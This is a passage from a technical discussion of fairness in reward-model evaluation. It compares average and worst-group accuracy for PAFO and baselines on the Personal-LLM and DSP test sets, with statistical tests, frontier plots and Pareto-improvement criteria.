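PAFO's minority accuracy is 1.7 points higher than that of the model with extra minority weight. This is a difference of five pairs in 300, with a standard error of about 3.6 points if the two results are independent. Comparing the models pair by pair couldn't make the difference significant at the usual 5% level. In the most favourable case, PAFO would be right on five pairs that the other model got wrong and the models would agree on all the rest, which would give a p-value of 0.06.

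PAFO gets 14 more pairs right than the model it started from, a lead of 4.7 points. That lead is statistically significant only if one model was right and the other wrong on at most about 15% of the pairs, and the published percentages don't show whether that was the case.

The 18-point lead over the plain model is almost five standard errors, and it would remain significant even if correlation between pairs from the same user produced a design effect of up to about six. But about three quarters of the lead comes from personalisation rather than PAFO, since personalisation alone raises minority accuracy from 56.7% to 70.3%.

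The 15 minority users may also represent only two or three kinds of preference. Zhao and colleagues drew each user's weights from a distribution so uneven that nearly all the weight usually falls on one of the ten reward models, so the 100 users have roughly ten sets of preferences between them. Adding more simulated users of the same kinds would reduce the sampling error but would not show whether the method works for other unusual preferences.

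The model trained further on minority data shows why the minimum and the average should be read together. Compared with the personalised starting model, it gains 16.3 points on the minority and loses 14.8 on the majority, which is now its worst group. The paper's text reports these changes as relative percentages, 23.2 and −16.6. The model has a higher minimum than the starting model and a slightly higher equal-weight average, but its size-weighted average is ten points lower. By the formula at the start of this section, the two models' size-weighted averages would be equal only if minority users made up about 48% of the total. The model's minimum is almost the same as PAFO's, but its size-weighted average is 12 points lower.

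### The second PAFO test set

The other test set, DSP, is larger and has five types of user, each preferring a different style of response. The academic type makes up 60% of users and the business type 25%, and together they form the majority. The entertainment, literature and normal types make up 5% each and form the minority. DSP has 500 users with 20 pairs each, and its results are consistent with 1,500 minority pairs and 8,500 majority pairs.

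Zhao and colleagues pool the three minority types into one score, which is 74.5% for PAFO. Accuracy on one of those types could be much lower. If the model were right on every pair for two of them, its accuracy on the third would be 23%. That is very unlikely, but the worst-group accuracy over the five types could still be well below 74.5%. Reporting accuracy for each of the five types would have shown whether it is.

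PAFO again has higher minority accuracy than the model with extra minority weight, by 1.7 points with a standard error of 1.6. Its majority accuracy is also higher, by 2.3 points with a standard error of 0.6. On this test set, the evidence that PAFO improves on simple reweighting is therefore weaker for minority users than for majority users.

How Zhao and colleagues tuned the reweighting method probably contributed to this pattern. They tried only three weights for minority pairs, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, with majority pairs at 1. Giving the two groups equal total weight would require a minority weight of about 5.7. Among the settings that improved fairness, they chose the one with the best majority accuracy. That choice suits their aim of avoiding harm to the majority, but it doesn't show how far reweighting could raise minority accuracy. PAFO also has a tuned setting, chosen from four values.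 The paper describes 20 training pairs and 20 test pairs per user and no separate validation set. If the test pairs guided the choice, PAFO's reported accuracy is probably a little too high.

### Other studies that report both numbers

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) give six scores and an average for each reward model. They freeze the reward model and train a simple classifier on its internal representation of a response to predict whether the response is, for example, harmful, correct or wordy. They test each quality on about 1,000 items and don't use preference pairs.

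Two small models have almost the same average in the easier version of this test, 74.6% for GPM-Gemma-2B and 74.4% for RM-Gemma-2B. GPM-Gemma-2B's lowest score is 63.8%, on helpfulness, while RM-Gemma-2B's is 54.5%, on harmlessness. A developer who looked only at the averages would miss that RM-Gemma-2B's representation poorly predicts whether a response is harmful.

The six scores have different chance levels, however. Five of the 16 models in the table score exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their classifiers gave every response the more common label. A score of 90.9% on complexity may therefore reflect no knowledge of it, even though a much lower score, such as 63.8% on helpfulness, may reflect some. Both the minimum and the average of these scores depend on how evenly the labels are split as well as on skill.

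Fairness studies often report accuracy next to a gap between groups. Choi and colleagues trained a reward model to treat demographic groups alike and used it to choose answers to questions that are deliberately too vague to answer from the text. With the language model Gemma-2-2b, accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.9% to 63.2%, while the test's bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8. Neither score gives the accuracy for the group that the model served worst.

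Some researchers build the trade-off into training. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, giving more weight to countries with higher losses. This raised accuracy for the worst-performing country, averaged over five runs. They warn that optimizing only for the worst group may be too cautious and may lower average performance, so they also offer a version with a parameter that balances the two. They expect the method to help little when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

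Khalaf and colleagues use a comparable setting in their mixtures of language models, a radius that limits how far the group proportions may move from those in the data. A larger radius puts more emphasis on the worst group. They also found that, for the five pairs of models that divided LMArena's groups most, two groups preferred opposite models 42–47% of the time. For such pairs, the model with the higher pooled win rate may be the less popular one in many groups, and a different mix of voters could reverse the order.

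### Reporting both scores with intervals

The simplest report gives each group's accuracy and size, the lowest group accuracy, and an average with the weights used to compute it. For PAFO on Personal-LLM, it would list accuracies of 75.0% (69.8 to 79.6) for the minority and 91.1% (89.6 to 92.3) for the majority. The ranges are Wilson intervals, which treat the pairs as independent. They would probably be wider if they accounted for several pairs coming from the same user.

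The main advantage of reporting each group's accuracy is that readers can apply their own weights. Someone who expects 30% of users to be in the minority group can calculate that PAFO would average 86.2% accuracy and the model trained further on minority data would average 78.1%. Readers can also see which group has the lowest accuracy and whether it is the same group for every model.

Reporting both average and worst-group accuracy doesn't settle which model is better when one has the higher average and the other has the higher worst-group accuracy. Researchers can then emphasise whichever number favours their own method, unless they state in advance which one decides the comparison. With many groups, worst-group accuracy also needs the special intervals described earlier.

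### Frontier plots

A frontier plot shows each model as a point, with average accuracy on one axis and worst-group accuracy on the other. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Choi and colleagues use a similar plot, with accuracy on one axis and violation of a fairness criterion on the other. Each point in their plot comes from a different strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour.

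Such a plot is useful for comparing many versions of one method. It separates settings that nobody should choose from those that involve a trade-off, without requiring the researcher to say how much a point of average accuracy is worth. It can also show a good compromise, such as a setting that greatly improves the minimum with almost no loss in the average.

The choice of axes can change which models are on the frontier. PAFO is the only frontier model in the Personal-LLM table when the axes are the size-weighted average and the minimum. If the axes are minority and majority accuracy instead, the model trained further on minority data is also on the frontier, because it has the highest minority accuracy.

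Sampling error also affects the frontier. On DSP, the frontier for minority and majority accuracy has four models. Three of them, including PAFO, differ in majority accuracy by less than 0.3 points, with a standard error of about 0.6. A new test set could easily remove one of the three or add another model. Error bars show this uncertainty. As with checkpoints, the frontier is also more likely to include models that scored well by chance, so the chosen models need a final test on fresh pairs.

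### Low quantiles and other single scores

A low quantile, such as the accuracy that 20% of groups fall below, is less sensitive to one unlucky group than the minimum is. With 20 groups of 100 pairs, all with a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest score averages 7.5 points below the true accuracy, and the fourth-lowest averages about 3.7 points below it. A low quantile may also predict training results well. Frick and colleagues' results are consistent with this but don't establish it.

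A low quantile of the group scores can miss some failures. If a reward model ranks the responses to every legal question backwards but does well in the other 19 groups, the fourth-lowest score hardly changes. A low quantile also isn't a lower bound on accuracy in future use, so it doesn't suit safety requirements. With only five or six groups, it is little more than an average of the two lowest scores, and the result depends on how the software interpolates between them.

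Another option is to blend the average and the minimum, with a weight $\lambda$ on the minimum:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\bar A + \lambda\, A_{\text{worst}}$$

This always gives a ranking, but the ranking depends on $\lambda$, whose value is hard to justify. In the Personal-LLM results, the model trained further on minority data scores higher than the personalised starting model only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.71.

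A range of plausible group shares is easier to defend because people can estimate those shares. Suppose a developer expects minority users to make up between 5% and 30% of the total. The lowest average accuracy over that range is 86.2% for PAFO, 83.6% for the starting model and 75.1% for the model trained further on minority data. This score equals an ordinary average when the range is a single value, and the lowest group accuracy when the range covers every possible mix. The result depends on the developer's range, and the minority share in a new group of users can fall outside it.

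Zhao and colleagues also measure how much accuracy varies from user to user. One measure is the standard deviation of users' accuracies divided by their mean. With 20 pairs per user, sampling error accounts for about a third of the variance between users in PAFO's results on Personal-LLM. Another measure is the slope of a line relating a user's accuracy to how many others share their preferences. The slope shows directly whether a model is less accurate for people with rare preferences, but a model that scored responses at random would have a slope of zero, the best possible value.

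### Requiring that no group gets worse

Zhao and colleagues consider a new model successful if it does at least as well as an existing model in every group and better in at least one. Economists call this a Pareto improvement. The rule doesn't require weighting the groups, and it protects groups that an average or a minimum would allow a developer to sacrifice. The model trained further on minority data fails this test because it does worse on the majority.

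When there are many groups, a rule that no group's measured accuracy may fall will almost always reject a new model that is exactly as accurate as the old one in every group. Each measured accuracy is about equally likely to rise or fall, so the chance that none falls is about 3% with five independent groups and 0.1% with ten. Evaluators therefore need a margin, such as requiring strong evidence that no group has lost more than three points.

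Even with a margin, the rule takes a lot of data. Suppose there are five groups, the new model is truly as accurate as the old one in each, and exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of the pairs. The evaluator then needs about 1,900 pairs per group for an 80% chance of showing that every group is within the three-point margin, with a 5% error rate in each group's test.

The outcome also depends on the model used for comparison. On DSP, PAFO beats its personalised starting model in both reported groups, so it passes. Compared with the plain model, it gains 43 points on the minority but gets four fewer of the 8,500 majority pairs right, so it fails under the literal rule.

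The rule can block a worthwhile correction when the old model is flawed. For example, the length correction that Zhao, Cai and colleagues tested lowered accuracy on pairs where the better response was longer. Part of the old model's accuracy on those pairs came from a bias toward longer responses. Under the rule, losing that advantage would count as harm, and the developer would have to keep the biased model.
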